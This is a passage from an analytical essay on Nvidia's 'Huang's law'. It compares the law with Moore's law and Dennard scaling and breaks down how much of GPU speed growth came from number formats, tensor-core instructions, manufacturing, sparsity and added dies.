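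Delivered speed can also rise while the hardware stays the same. Dally told his Singapore audience that companies "cherry-pick" results, and he recommended MLPerf, a set of standard AI tasks on which manufacturers submit timed runs. Nvidia had about a week to prepare the H100 for one round, and six months later the same hardware ran 2.5 to 3 times faster because engineers had tuned the software. In his 2023 slides, new software speeds up the A100 by as much as 2.5 times, and the H100 trains one network 6.7 times faster than the first A100 submission two and a half years earlier. The dense FP16 peak rose only about 3.2 times between those chips, so better software or a shorter number format must account for the rest. The 6.7-fold gain works out to 2.1 times a year, but it is the largest among eight tasks.

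The gains can be even larger in inference. Huang showed one system going from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000 after a software update. A sevenfold gain like this counts toward Huang's law only if the law describes everything Nvidia sells with its GPUs, rather than the GPUs alone.

### The case for measuring whole systems

Huang would include every part of the system. He joked in the 2026 keynote that he used to hold up a chip when he talked about Hopper, whereas Vera Rubin means the entire system. His commercial argument is that customers now buy whole systems. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, and said nobody would risk that much without confidence that the whole site would work. He added that when suppliers do not talk to each other, each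 builds in spare capacity to be safe, and that designing the parts together recovers some of that waste.

The technical argument is stronger. A large language model does not fit on one GPU, so the GPUs that share it must keep exchanging results, and faster arithmetic helps little if they spend their time waiting for each other. Nvidia's switches therefore add up partial results from many GPUs as the data passes through, which Dally says halves the traffic. This improvement would not show up in measurements of a single chip.

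Nvidia's use of Groq's technology is a clearer example. A Groq 3 chip reads its memory at 150 terabytes per second, nearly seven times Rubin's rate, but holds only 500 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, which would fill 1,000 Groq chips but fits on two Rubin GPUs. Nvidia's software splits the work of generating each token between the two kinds of chip, with Rubin handling attention and Groq most of the rest. Huang claims up to 35 times more output per megawatt for the fastest services. If that holds up in use, it would make little sense to credit the gain to either chip alone.

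There are good reasons to measure systems, provided that the comparison holds their size constant. A rack with 72 GPUs will outperform a server with eight even if GPUs never improve. Huang usually holds power constant, arguing that a site with a one-gigawatt supply can never draw two. That makes sense for an operator who cannot get more electricity, but it leaves out the price of the equipment. He estimates that land, power and buildings account for only $15 billion to $17 billion of the cost of a gigawatt site, so roughly 70% of the money goes on computers, networking and storage. A system that produced twice the tokens per watt at three times the price could easily make each token more expensive.

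Nvidia also quotes cost per token, and promises up to a tenfold reduction from Blackwell to Rubin. This measure is closer to what a customer wants to know, but it depends on the model, the speed of service and the price of the hardware.

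## How Huang's law differs from Moore's law

Huang's law is about GPU performance, and no version of it includes a price. Moore's law began as a claim about cost, and it concerned the number of components on a chip, not the chip's speed. The two laws are connected because Nvidia built its faster GPUs partly with the extra transistors that Moore's law predicted. How much of the gain came from those transistors is disputed.

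### What Moore forecast

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, described a manufacturing trade-off in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Putting more components (transistors, resistors and so on) on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect, so fewer chips work, and past a certain point the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip, fewer than the most anyone could fit. Moore observed that this lowest-cost number had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975.

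Moore drew his line through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and the earliest represented a single component. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, reads the other four as 8, 16, 32 and 64 components in successive years from 1962 to 1965. Ten more yearly doublings would give 65,536 components in 1975.

The forecast held for the next ten years. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had roughly doubled every year since 1959, growing about 65,000-fold. He attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways to waste less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring. The densest memory chips had little waste left to remove, and Moore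 thought cleverness could contribute another factor of four at most. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. This is roughly consistent with his figures, since the 640-fold growth from larger chips and finer lines over 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

The 1975 paper plots the most complex chips of each year and drops the condition of minimum cost. Later writers usually count only transistors. Modern versions of the law usually keep the two-year doubling and add that it comes at little extra cost.

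### Dennard scaling and the 18-month version

Neither of Moore's forecasts was about speed. For about three decades, however, smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and the effect is now called Dennard scaling. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower its voltage in the same proportion, the transistor takes up about half the area and can switch about 1.4 times as often. The power it uses is proportional to its capacitance multiplied by the square of its voltage and by its switching frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7), or about half. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, without getting any hotter.

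David House, an Intel executive, combined the growing number of transistors with their rising speed and concluded that chip performance would double every 18 months. The Chip Letter points out that people often attribute this figure to Moore, who made no such prediction. Nvidia has also described Moore's law in terms of performance. On the company's blog, Merritt calls it an observation that performance should double every two years. In 2022 Huang described it as twice the performance at the same cost "every year and a half" and declared it "completely over", according to Slashdot's *'Moore's Law Is Dead,' Says Nvidia CEO*.

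Dennard scaling ended around 2006. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage much with each new generation, because very small transistors leak current even when they are off. Raising the clock speed further would have overheated the chips, so CPU clocks levelled off at around 3.5 billion cycles per second. Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors for more cores and, later, specialised circuits.

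The cost part of Moore's law lasted longer, but it too is now in doubt. The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) that the price of each square millimetre of finished wafer is rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. If so, a transistor made on the newest process costs more than one made on the previous process.

### Huang's "ten times in five years"

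In 2018, Huang compared his 25-fold gain with House's version of Moore's law, in which performance doubles every 18 months and so grows about 10-fold in five years (2^(60/18) ≈ 10). Other versions of Moore's law change the contrast considerably.

| Version of Moore's law | Growth in five years | Nvidia's 25 times, relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Components double every year (Moore, 1965) | 32 times | 0.8 |
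| Performance doubles every 18 months (House) | 10 times | 2.5 |
| Transistors double every two years (Moore, 1975) | 5.7 times | 4.4 |

If Huang had used a two-year doubling, the version of Moore's law most favorable to Nvidia, he could have claimed a lead of 4.4 times instead of 2.5. But the yearly doubling that Moore saw in the 1960s and early 1970s was faster than Huang's "supercharged" law.

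The 18-month version of Moore's law is about performance, as Huang's law is, but it describes an era that ended long before 2013, when Huang's five years began. A chart in The Chip Letter shows single-thread CPU speed lagging behind the exponential trend for more than a decade. For programs that depend on one thread, the gap between GPUs and CPUs was therefore growing faster than Huang's comparison suggests. The 5.7 figure refers to growth in the number of transistors, and a chip with 5.7 times as many transistors may be more or less than 5.7 times as fast.

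The slower version of Huang's law sets a minimum growth rate of one doubling every two years, the same rate as Moore's law since 1975. In this form, Huang's law differs from Moore's law only in what it counts and what it leaves out.

### Cost, record and coordination

| | Moore's law | Huang's law |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | Components, later transistors, per chip | Speed on AI work |
| Cost | Part of the claim | Not part of the claim |
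| Record when named | About a decade or more | Five years |
| Who sustains it | Hundreds of companies | Mainly Nvidia and its suppliers |
| Shared industry plan | Yes | No |

Huang's law is easier to satisfy because it leaves out cost. A GPU that is twice as fast and twice as expensive counts as a full doubling, though a buyer with a fixed budget gains nothing. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the release prices of these chips doubled about every five years. They contrast this with the heyday of Moore's law and Dennard scaling, when faster CPUs did not generally require more energy or higher prices.

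The two laws also got their names at different stages. Moore published a forecast in 1965 and did not call it a law. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, first called it one in the early 1970s, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*, though some accounts date the name to shortly after 1975. By either date, the forecast had been tested against several years of new chips. Perry named Huang's law based on the same five years of data that had suggested it.

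Mims wrote in the 2020 column that Moore's law took tens of thousands of engineers at hundreds of companies, and that Nvidia was likewise not alone in driving Huang's law. That is true of Mims's broad version, which includes phone chips, but the performance figures that people quote for Huang's law are nearly all for Nvidia's products. Nvidia still depends on TSMC and on memory chip makers to produce them, and Dally estimated in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years.

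Moore's law also worked as a timetable. Brooks gives the example of computer memory, where each new chip held four times as many bits as the last. Every manufacturer of 16-kilobit chips knew when customers would expect 64 kilobits, and therefore when to have samples ready. Computer designers could plan a machine two years ahead around chips that did not yet exist. Equipment makers also had a target, because doubling the number of components in an area means reducing their width and length by 29%. The timetable could slip, and companies agreed among themselves on when to slow it down. Mollick (2006) quotes a description of the law as "the only stable ruler" for companies and finds this odd because Moore had changed the rate after ten years, but firms can coordinate around a changing schedule as long as they all follow the same one.

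Huang's law has no comparable role. Nvidia publishes a roadmap that its customers and suppliers plan around, but it covers only one company's products, which rivals try to beat. Dally's explanation of the pace starts with demand. He said in Singapore that Nvidia feels "very responsible for not holding up progress" by AI developers.

### Hruska's dependence argument

Joel Hruska's rebuttal of September 2020, *There's No Such Thing as 'Huang's Law'*, attacked the idea that the law was a separate trend at all. "Huang's Law can't exist independently of Moore's Law", he wrote, in a passage that The Chip Letter quotes. His reason was that most of the jumps in Nvidia's performance coincided with a move to a new process node. (He also thought that the name was premature and that the easy gains would run out.)

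Dally's chart colours each GPU by its node, so readers can check the timing. The table compares each main data-centre chip with the one before. The last column excludes gains from shorter number formats, sparsity and Blackwell's second die.

| Step | Process node | Gain on Dally's chart | Gain with format, sparsity and die count fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler to Maxwell | 28nm, unchanged | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
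| Maxwell to Pascal | 28nm to 16nm | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Pascal to Volta | 16nm, unchanged | 5.9 times | 5.9 times |
| Volta to Ampere | 16nm to 7nm | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| Ampere to Hopper | 7nm to 5nm | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Hopper to Blackwell | 5nm to 4nm | 5 times | 1.3 times |

Hruska was right about the timing. When he wrote, the two steps that came with a new node had a combined gain of 31 times, and the two that didn't had a combined gain of 10 times. But Nvidia tends to introduce new features and new nodes together, so the fact that a gain came with a new node is weak evidence that the node caused it. With format and sparsity held fixed, the two new-node steps up to 2020 give a combined gain of only about 4 times, while the other two still give 10. Volta, which introduced the first tensor cores and used the same node as Pascal, has the largest step in the last column.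 Turing, which the table omits, also used that node and added tensor-core instructions for 8-bit integers, so part of the tenfold gain credited here to Ampere was available before the move to 7nm.

### How much to credit to manufacturing

Dally has in effect answered Hruska by estimating how much of the gain came from newer manufacturing processes. In 2023 he said that the move from 28nm to 5nm contributed a factor of only 2.5 to a total gain of 1,000 times. In Singapore he said that the move from 28nm to 4nm contributed a factor of 3 to a total gain of 5,000 times.

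These figures measure performance per watt. Dally said that, judging by the node names, the gain would be about sevenfold (28 divided by 4), but that the names are "a little bit made up". He considers the spacing of the metal wires on the chip the better guide, and it shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

That spacing is a length, but transistors fill an area. If both dimensions shrink by a factor of 2.8, nearly eight times as many transistors fit in the same space. Nvidia's published figures are consistent with this. The K20X of 2012 has 7.1 billion transistors on about 560 square millimetres, and the H100 of 2022 has 80 billion on 814, so density rose by a factor of 7.8 and the number of transistors by a factor of 11. The B200 of 2024 has 208 billion transistors on two dies, 29 times as many as the K20X, but doubling every two years would have given 64 times as many over those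 12 years.

How much of the H100's thousandfold gain came from manufacturing depends on the measure used. A gain of 1,000 times is almost exactly ten doublings, which makes the comparison easier.

| Measure of manufacturing progress, K20X to H100 | Factor | Doublings out of ten | Factor left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per watt (Dally) | 2.5 | 1.3 | 400 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 7.8 | 3.0 | 130 |
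| Transistors per chip | 11 | 3.5 | 90 |
| Transistors per chip × clock speed | 28 | 4.8 | 35 |

Counting doublings also avoids the common mistake of treating a factor of 2.5 as a tiny fraction of 1,000. The factors multiply, so without the factor of 2.5 the total would have been 400. The Chip Letter makes a version of this mistake when it credits process improvements with only a fortieth of the gain.

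Dally's choice makes sense because heat has limited how much of a chip can work at once since Dennard scaling ended, so extra transistors are of little use if the chip cannot power them. If the energy per operation falls by a factor of 2.5, a chip with a fixed power supply can do 2.5 times as many operations in the same time. The 2.9-fold rise in FP32 arithmetic per watt from the K20X to the A100 fits this well.

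But Nvidia did not keep power fixed. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, about three times as much as the K20X. Multiplying Dally's 2.5 by this threefold increase suggests that an unchanged design, made larger on the new process, could have been about 7.5 times as fast. Dally's four factors already multiply to 1,000 without the extra power, so his list is best read as a rough guide to the sources of the gain. His figure for manufacturing is probably a lower bound. Multiplying the increase in transistors by the increase in clock speed gives something closer to an upper bound, because it ignores heat and counts faster clocks as a manufacturing gain even though they came partly from design.

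Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to settle the question with a model. They used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate the gain in speed expected from a chip's transistors, process node, clock speed and power limit. They then divided the chip's actual gain by this expected gain to find the part due to design and software, which they call the "chip specialization return". In the model, an 800-square-millimetre chip made at 5nm has about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45nm chip if power is unlimited, but only about 300 times with a limit of 800 watts.

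Their results for graphics are close to Hruska's view. Between the 65nm and 16nm generations, GPU frame rates in 24 video games rose by a factor of 13 to 16, but better chip design contributed a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. The performance of Bitcoin-mining chips per unit of area rose by a factor of 510, and better transistors contributed a factor of 307.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff got different results for neural networks when they looked at versions of AlexNet on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Throughput rose 24-fold over a few years in which the chips used only two process nodes, and the return from design reached a factor of six. In an article for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, they wrote that returns in deep learning were still improving because the field was new. The GPU results stop at Pascal, which came before tensor cores,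 and video games would hardly have used tensor cores anyway. The study therefore shows that GPU progress can depend almost entirely on transistors, without showing that this was true of progress in AI.

### Tensor cores and the supply of transistors

All these methods treat manufacturing and design as separate, but a new design may be practical only because transistors have become plentiful. Tensor cores may be an example, because they take up room on a chip that still has to do everything else a GPU does.

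The economic side of this argument is strong. Brooks recalls that specialised computers of the 1980s, such as the Lisp Machine, failed because ordinary processors soon overtook them. Once CPU improvement slowed, a specialised circuit could keep its lead for longer. *Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026) attributes a decade of opportunities for specialised hardware to rising transistor density combined with stalled voltages. Designers had more transistors than they could run at full speed together, so they gave up little by devoting some of them to circuits that only certain programs use.

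Matrix circuits did not technically need a newer process, though. Google built its first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for running neural networks, at 28nm, the same node as the K20X. It could perform up to 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 23 times the K20X's FP32 peak, on a smaller chip. Google gave up the flexibility of a GPU, and much of the advantage came from the shorter number format. Still, the chip shows that most of what Dally credits to shorter formats and complex instructions was possible with the transistors of 2012.

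With the V100, Nvidia added such circuits to a full GPU without using a finer process. The V100 has 38% more transistors than the P100 (21.1 billion compared with 15.3 billion), mainly because the chip is a third larger, but its peak FP16 throughput is nearly six times as high.

The first tensor cores owed little to Moore's law, but most of the growth in their FP16 speed over the next five years came with more and faster transistors. From the V100 to the H100, the dense FP16 peak increased by a factor of 7.9, the number of transistors by 3.8 and the clock speed by 1.2. The increases in transistors and clock speed multiply to 4.5, which leaves a factor of only about 1.7 for better use of each transistor.

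## Which gains can happen only once

Manufacturing explains only part of the growth on Dally's charts. Several of the other sources of growth have limits that engineers can calculate in advance.

### Ceilings and the room left

Suppose a chip's speed is the product of several factors, one for each way designers have improved it. A factor is a one-time gain if it has a ceiling it cannot exceed however much designers spend on it. Dividing the ceiling by the gain so far and taking the base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings left. For example, designers can halve the length of a 32-bit number five times before they reach a single bit. Nvidia has halved it three times, to 4 bits, so at most two halvings remain.

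Chips keep the speed they get from a one-time gain, but the growth ends. A 12.5-fold gain spread over 12 years raises speed by 23% a year. If the gain has then reached its ceiling, it adds no further speed in year 13.

An improvement is used up when almost no room is left for more. It is bounded with room left when it has a ceiling that chips are still well below. It is repeatable with increasing resources when it has no known ceiling but each repetition takes more silicon, power or money than the last.

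### Dally's two breakdowns

In his 2023 slides, Dally divided the thousandfold gain from the K20X to the H100 into four factors. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he did the same for the gain from the K20X to Blackwell and added a fifth factor.

| Source of the gain | To the H100 (2023 list) | To Blackwell (2026 list) | Doublings in the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 | 5.0 |
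| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Second die | none | 2 | 1.0 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 12.2 |

The latest step, from 1,000 to 4,800 (which Dally rounds to 5,000), was a factor of 4.8. Comparing the lists shows that moving from FP8 to FP4 contributed a factor of 2, the second die another factor of 2, and manufacturing only 1.2. Complex instructions and sparsity, which had supplied nearly half of the doublings up to the H100, added nothing.

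### Shorter numbers

Binary multiplication, like long multiplication on paper, multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, so two 32-bit numbers need 1,024 one-bit products and two 16-bit numbers need 256. Dally therefore estimates that halving the bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to a quarter. His slides include figures from the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz that support this for integers. On a 45nm process, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. The ratio is 15.5, close to the 16 expected from two halvings.

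Dally credits number formats with a 32-fold gain. Halving the number of bits three times, at a fourfold gain each, would give 64. But his chart measures speed, and FP4 runs only twice as fast as FP8 on the first Blackwell chips, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia. The last halving therefore contributes a factor of two instead of four, which gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32.

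Each further halving should also bring a smaller gain, because a network has to add up all those products and the energy of an integer addition falls only in proportion to the number of bits. Tensor cores also keep the final total in FP32, however short the inputs are. The table below applies the square rule to Horowitz's 8-bit figure and adds 0.1 picojoules for a 32-bit integer addition.

| Bits per input | Multiplication (picojoules) | With a 32-bit addition | Gain over the row above |
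|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.30 | |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.0 times |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.11 | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 1.1 times |

This underestimates real tensor cores, which can sum several products in narrower circuits before they update the total. But at four bits the multiplier already uses the smaller part of the energy, so shrinking it further saves little. Moving data also uses energy, in proportion to the number of bits moved. In one of Nvidia's research accelerators, arithmetic took 47% of the energy, so eliminating that energy use entirely would have made the chip only 1.9 times as efficient.

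Designers can also speed up a format by giving it more of the chip. The later Blackwell chips run FP4 three times as fast as FP8, and Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia made room by removing many of the circuits for 64-bit numbers, which scientists need but AI developers don't. This works only while there are other circuits to remove, and it slows the formats that used them. For example, Rubin performs 250 trillion INT8 operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware. The A100 performed 624 trillion without sparsity in 2020, when INT8 was the format on Dally's chart.

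### How NVFP4 keeps its accuracy

NVFP4's shared scaling factors give more accuracy than MXFP4's, which must be powers of two. If the largest number in a group is 60, a factor of 8 reaches only 48, so MXFP4 has to use 16. The available values are then 0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 48, 64 and 96, and 96 is never used. NVFP4 stores the factor in FP8 and can use 10, which makes the top value exactly 60 and the steps finer. Because an FP8 factor has a limited range, NVFP4 adds a second factor, in FP32, for the whole array of numbers.

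Dally describes another technique, clipping. Most values in a network lie near zero, but a few lie far from it. If the scale covers these outliers, the available values are spaced more coarsely for all the others. It is often better to cut the outliers down to some limit and accept a large error on those few. Dally says that at the best limit, four bits do almost as well as six, and that scaling small groups of values separately helps roughly as much as adding another bit.

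These techniques also have limits. The shared factor already adds half a bit to each number. It would add one bit with groups of eight and two bits with groups of four, so each 4-bit number would then take up six bits.

### Training in four bits

In Nvidia's tests, finished models lost little accuracy when run in NVFP4. Training is harder, because small errors in each update can accumulate. Nvidia's 2025 report describes several remedies. One is stochastic rounding, which rounds 2.4 up to 3 in 40% of cases and down to 2 in the rest, so that the errors cancel on average. Another mixes the values within a group before rounding them, which spreads out any outlier.

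With these remedies, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 1% of an FP8 version's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did worse on programming, scoring 55.9% against 59.1% on one test, though Nvidia suspects this was due to noise in the evaluation.

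Nvidia kept 16% of the model's linear layers in BF16, a 16-bit format with about the same range as FP32, and also kept attention in higher precision than four bits. When it put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss stopped improving and rose uncontrollably.

Better methods have narrowed the gap since then but have not removed the need for those layers. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each, with the last 15% of layers in BF16. Compared with training entirely in BF16, the final loss was less than 1.2% higher for an 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% higher for a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. With all layers in NVFP4, the smaller model diverged after about 300 billion tokens.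 The team suspects that four bits are too few for these layers, in which case better rounding will not help. They also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are weak evidence about even smaller formats.

Four-bit training has nevertheless moved beyond experiments. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters that Nvidia pretrained with NVFP4, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion.

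The layers left in BF16 reduce the speedup from FP4 by more than their number suggests. On the first Blackwell chips, FP8 is twice as fast as BF16 and FP4 is four times as fast. If 15% of the matrix work stays in BF16 and the rest moves to FP4, the work takes 0.15 + 0.85/4 = 0.36 of the time it would take entirely in BF16, compared with 0.5 entirely in FP8. Switching from FP8 to FP4 then gives a speedup of 1.4 times instead of 2. On Rubin, where BF16 is much slower relative to FP8 and FP4, the same mixture would take about 8% longer than using FP8 throughout. Developers can avoid this by putting the sensitive layers in FP8, as Nvidia suggests they might, which would give a speedup of about 1.7 times over FP8 throughout.

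### Below four bits

Shorter formats make a model less accurate, but they also let developers fit a larger model in the same memory. *The case for 4-bit precision* (2022) compared trained models that took up equal memory, such as one with 60 billion parameters in 4 bits and one with 30 billion in 8. The larger model in fewer bits did better down to 4 bits, but at 3 bits the smaller model in more bits did better. This held for models from 19 million to 176 billion parameters.

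Studies of training have reached similar answers. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training in fewer bits has the same effect as removing some of the model's parameters. A shorter format is then a net gain only if the speedup outweighs the extra computation for the larger model needed to compensate. In *QuEST* (2025), training remained stable even with 1-bit weights and activations (the values that pass between layers), but the best trade-off was at about 4 bits, slightly ahead of 3. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) puts the best value between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of computation, and finds that it rises with the amount of computation. If that is right, the largest training runs have the least to gain from using fewer bits.

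Kumar and colleagues also found that shortening the numbers in a finished model does more damage the more data the model has trained on. *ThinkBit* (2026), however, reduced the weights of three Qwen3 models to two bits and retrained them to compensate. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 73.0, 92.2 and 94.8. The smallest 2-bit versions published by others scored 1.0, 35.2 and 85.2. The larger models lost less, which is encouraging for models far larger than these. Versions with four or more bits still scored higher, and an 8-bit model with 0.6 billion parameters outscored the 2-bit model with 1.7 billion.

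Two-bit weights do not by themselves make arithmetic faster, because the chip may still have to expand them before it multiplies. In Rubin's new 3-bit mode, for example, each weight is a 3-bit pointer to one of eight FP8 values in a table that 512 weights share (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*). The chip looks up the value and then multiplies in FP8, at half its dense FP4 speed. The mode does save memory, so the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six. This helps with generating text, where memory is the bottleneck, but it does not raise the peak speed on Dally's chart.

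Dally is more optimistic. In Singapore he said that Nvidia could go "quite a bit less than four bits", and that coding methods exist that use less than one bit per symbol. But such codes compress data, and a chip has to decode them before it can calculate. He also favours logarithmic numbers, which turn multiplication into addition. At four bits, their worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for floating point. Adding them is awkward, so he proposes sorting the products into a few running totals and converting only those at the end. According to the energy table above, however, multiplication no longer uses most of the energy.

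Going from four bits to one would make computation four times as fast if each halving of the bits doubled the speed, as the last one did. The accuracy results suggest that developers will gain much less than that, and perhaps nothing in training. The Chip Letter counts the move to shorter number formats among the easy gains that "will not be repeated".

### Complex instructions

Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to work on. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 picojoules on a 45nm process, about 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by one 16-bit multiplication and addition. Nvidia reduced this overhead per operation by making each instruction do more arithmetic.

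| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 20 times | 15.8 |
| Four of each | 8 | 6 | 5 times | 4.5 |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication (first tensor cores) | 128 | 110 | 0.27 times | 1.1 |

Energy per operation fell by a factor of 14 over these three steps, close to the 12.5 that Dally credits to complex instructions. A later instruction for 8-bit integers reduced the overhead again, and Dally says it is about 11% in the GPUs Nvidia now ships.

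This ceiling is the easiest to calculate. If the overhead is 11% of the arithmetic, a chip with no overhead would be 1.11 times as efficient. Dally's percentages for tensor cores look more like shares of the total, since he gives 22% for the first ones, and their overhead is 21% of the total (30/140) but 27% of the arithmetic (30/110). In that case the ceiling is 1/0.89, or 1.12. When the overhead was 20 times the arithmetic, removing it would have made a chip 21 times as efficient.

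The same figures show that Dally's factors are not independent. By Horowitz's numbers, a multiplication and addition in FP32 takes 4.6 picojoules, or 34.6 with the overhead, compared with a total of 31.5 in FP16. Halving the bits without changing the instructions would have saved only 9% of the energy. Shorter numbers helped as much as they did because tensor cores had removed most of the overhead. The split of the gain into factors of 32 and 12.5 is therefore partly arbitrary, and their product of 400 is more reliable than either factor.

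Rubin's tensor cores do twice as much FP8 and FP4 work per clock cycle as Blackwell's. Little overhead is left to remove, so most of that doubling must come from more arithmetic circuits, which need chip area and power.

Specialised circuits can still bring some gains outside matrix multiplication. Attention includes a step called softmax, which needs exponentials that tensor cores cannot compute. Patel and colleagues found that in FP8 on Hopper, this step took as many clock cycles as the matrix multiplications around it. If the two ran one after the other, doubling the speed of the tensor cores would make attention only 1.33 times as fast. Nvidia has responded by speeding up exponentials, and in 16-bit formats Rubin computes them four times as fast as the first Blackwell chips. This removes an obstacle to using the tensor cores fully but does not raise their peak speed.

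### Sparsity

Nvidia calls the usual pattern of structured sparsity 2:4 because it keeps two of every four weights. Developers then retrain the network so the remaining weights make up for the missing ones, and the chip stores the remaining weights with a record of their positions. The maximum speedup is one divided by the share of weights kept, so 2:4 sparsity can at most double the speed.

Ibarra and colleagues blame the pruning and retraining for the lack of users. Without sparsity, Dally's product falls from 4,800 to 2,400.

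Rubin also applies the pattern to activations while the model runs, which requires no retraining. In attention, the chip computes all the scores that compare tokens, then keeps two of every four. Softmax and the second matrix multiplication use only the scores it keeps. Nvidia calls this "simple, safe, and effective", but Ibarra and colleagues point out that the company has published no accuracy data, and early tests by the cloud company CoreWeave do not appear to use the feature. The two matrix multiplications are equally large and the first still runs in full, so the matrix work in attention falls by at most a quarter, which limits its speedup to 1.33 times.

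Nvidia is relying more on sparsity as it runs out of smaller number formats. ServeTheHome reported that the company's presentation at the 2026 Hot Chips conference showed a progression from FP8 through NVFP4 to "adaptive sparsity" in Rubin. Keeping only one value in four would double the maximum speedup again, and Dally's 2023 slides list lower densities among the future directions. His 2015 research with Song Han had shown that developers can remove most of a network's connections without losing accuracy. But the remaining connections were irregularly placed, which hardware handles badly, and Dally spent the next four or five years looking for a practical method. A fixed pattern is easy for the chip to process but sometimes forces developers to delete a weight that matters.

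Sparsity also saves a smaller share of memory when weights use fewer bits. If two of every four weights are kept, there are six possible pairs of positions, and recording which pair was kept takes at least 3 bits. A group of four 16-bit weights therefore shrinks from 64 bits to 35, a saving of 45%, while a group of four 4-bit weights shrinks from 16 bits to 11, a saving of 31%. Sparsity and shorter number formats also both rely on the network storing more information than it needs, so success with one probably leaves less room for the other.

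### More silicon

Lithography machines can expose only a limited area at once, known as the reticle limit, and the H100's die was already close to it. Blackwell and Rubin get around the limit by joining two full-size dies in one package. Nvidia could in principle add more dies, so this gain has no fixed ceiling. But it doubles the speed of "a GPU" by doubling the silicon, which also raises power use and manufacturing cost.

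The next doubling has already proved difficult. In 2025, Nvidia planned to double Rubin's FP4 speed by putting four dies in its successor, Rubin Ultra. Patel and colleagues noted that the package would exceed the industry's standard maximum of 120 millimetres on each side. In June 2026, Shilov described a report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version because of manufacturing concerns (*Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*).

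Costs are rising even when the number of dies stays the same. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the full cost of owning and running a Rubin GPU at $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for one in the first Blackwell racks, although both GPUs have two dies. Rubin's dense FP4 peak is 3.5 times as high, so its FP4 speed per dollar is about 1.8 times as high. Its FP16 peak is only 1.6 times as high, so each dollar buys about 18% less FP16 speed.

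Manufacturing gains can also be repeated, but at rising cost, however one measures their past contribution. Dally expects diminishing returns from new processes. Patel and colleagues add that moving to 3nm for Rubin packs logic circuits more densely but hardly shrinks on-chip memory. They estimate that Nvidia also freed 20% to 30% of the area of Rubin's main dies by moving the circuits for external links onto separate pieces of silicon, which it cannot do again with the same circuits.

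### The room left in each factor

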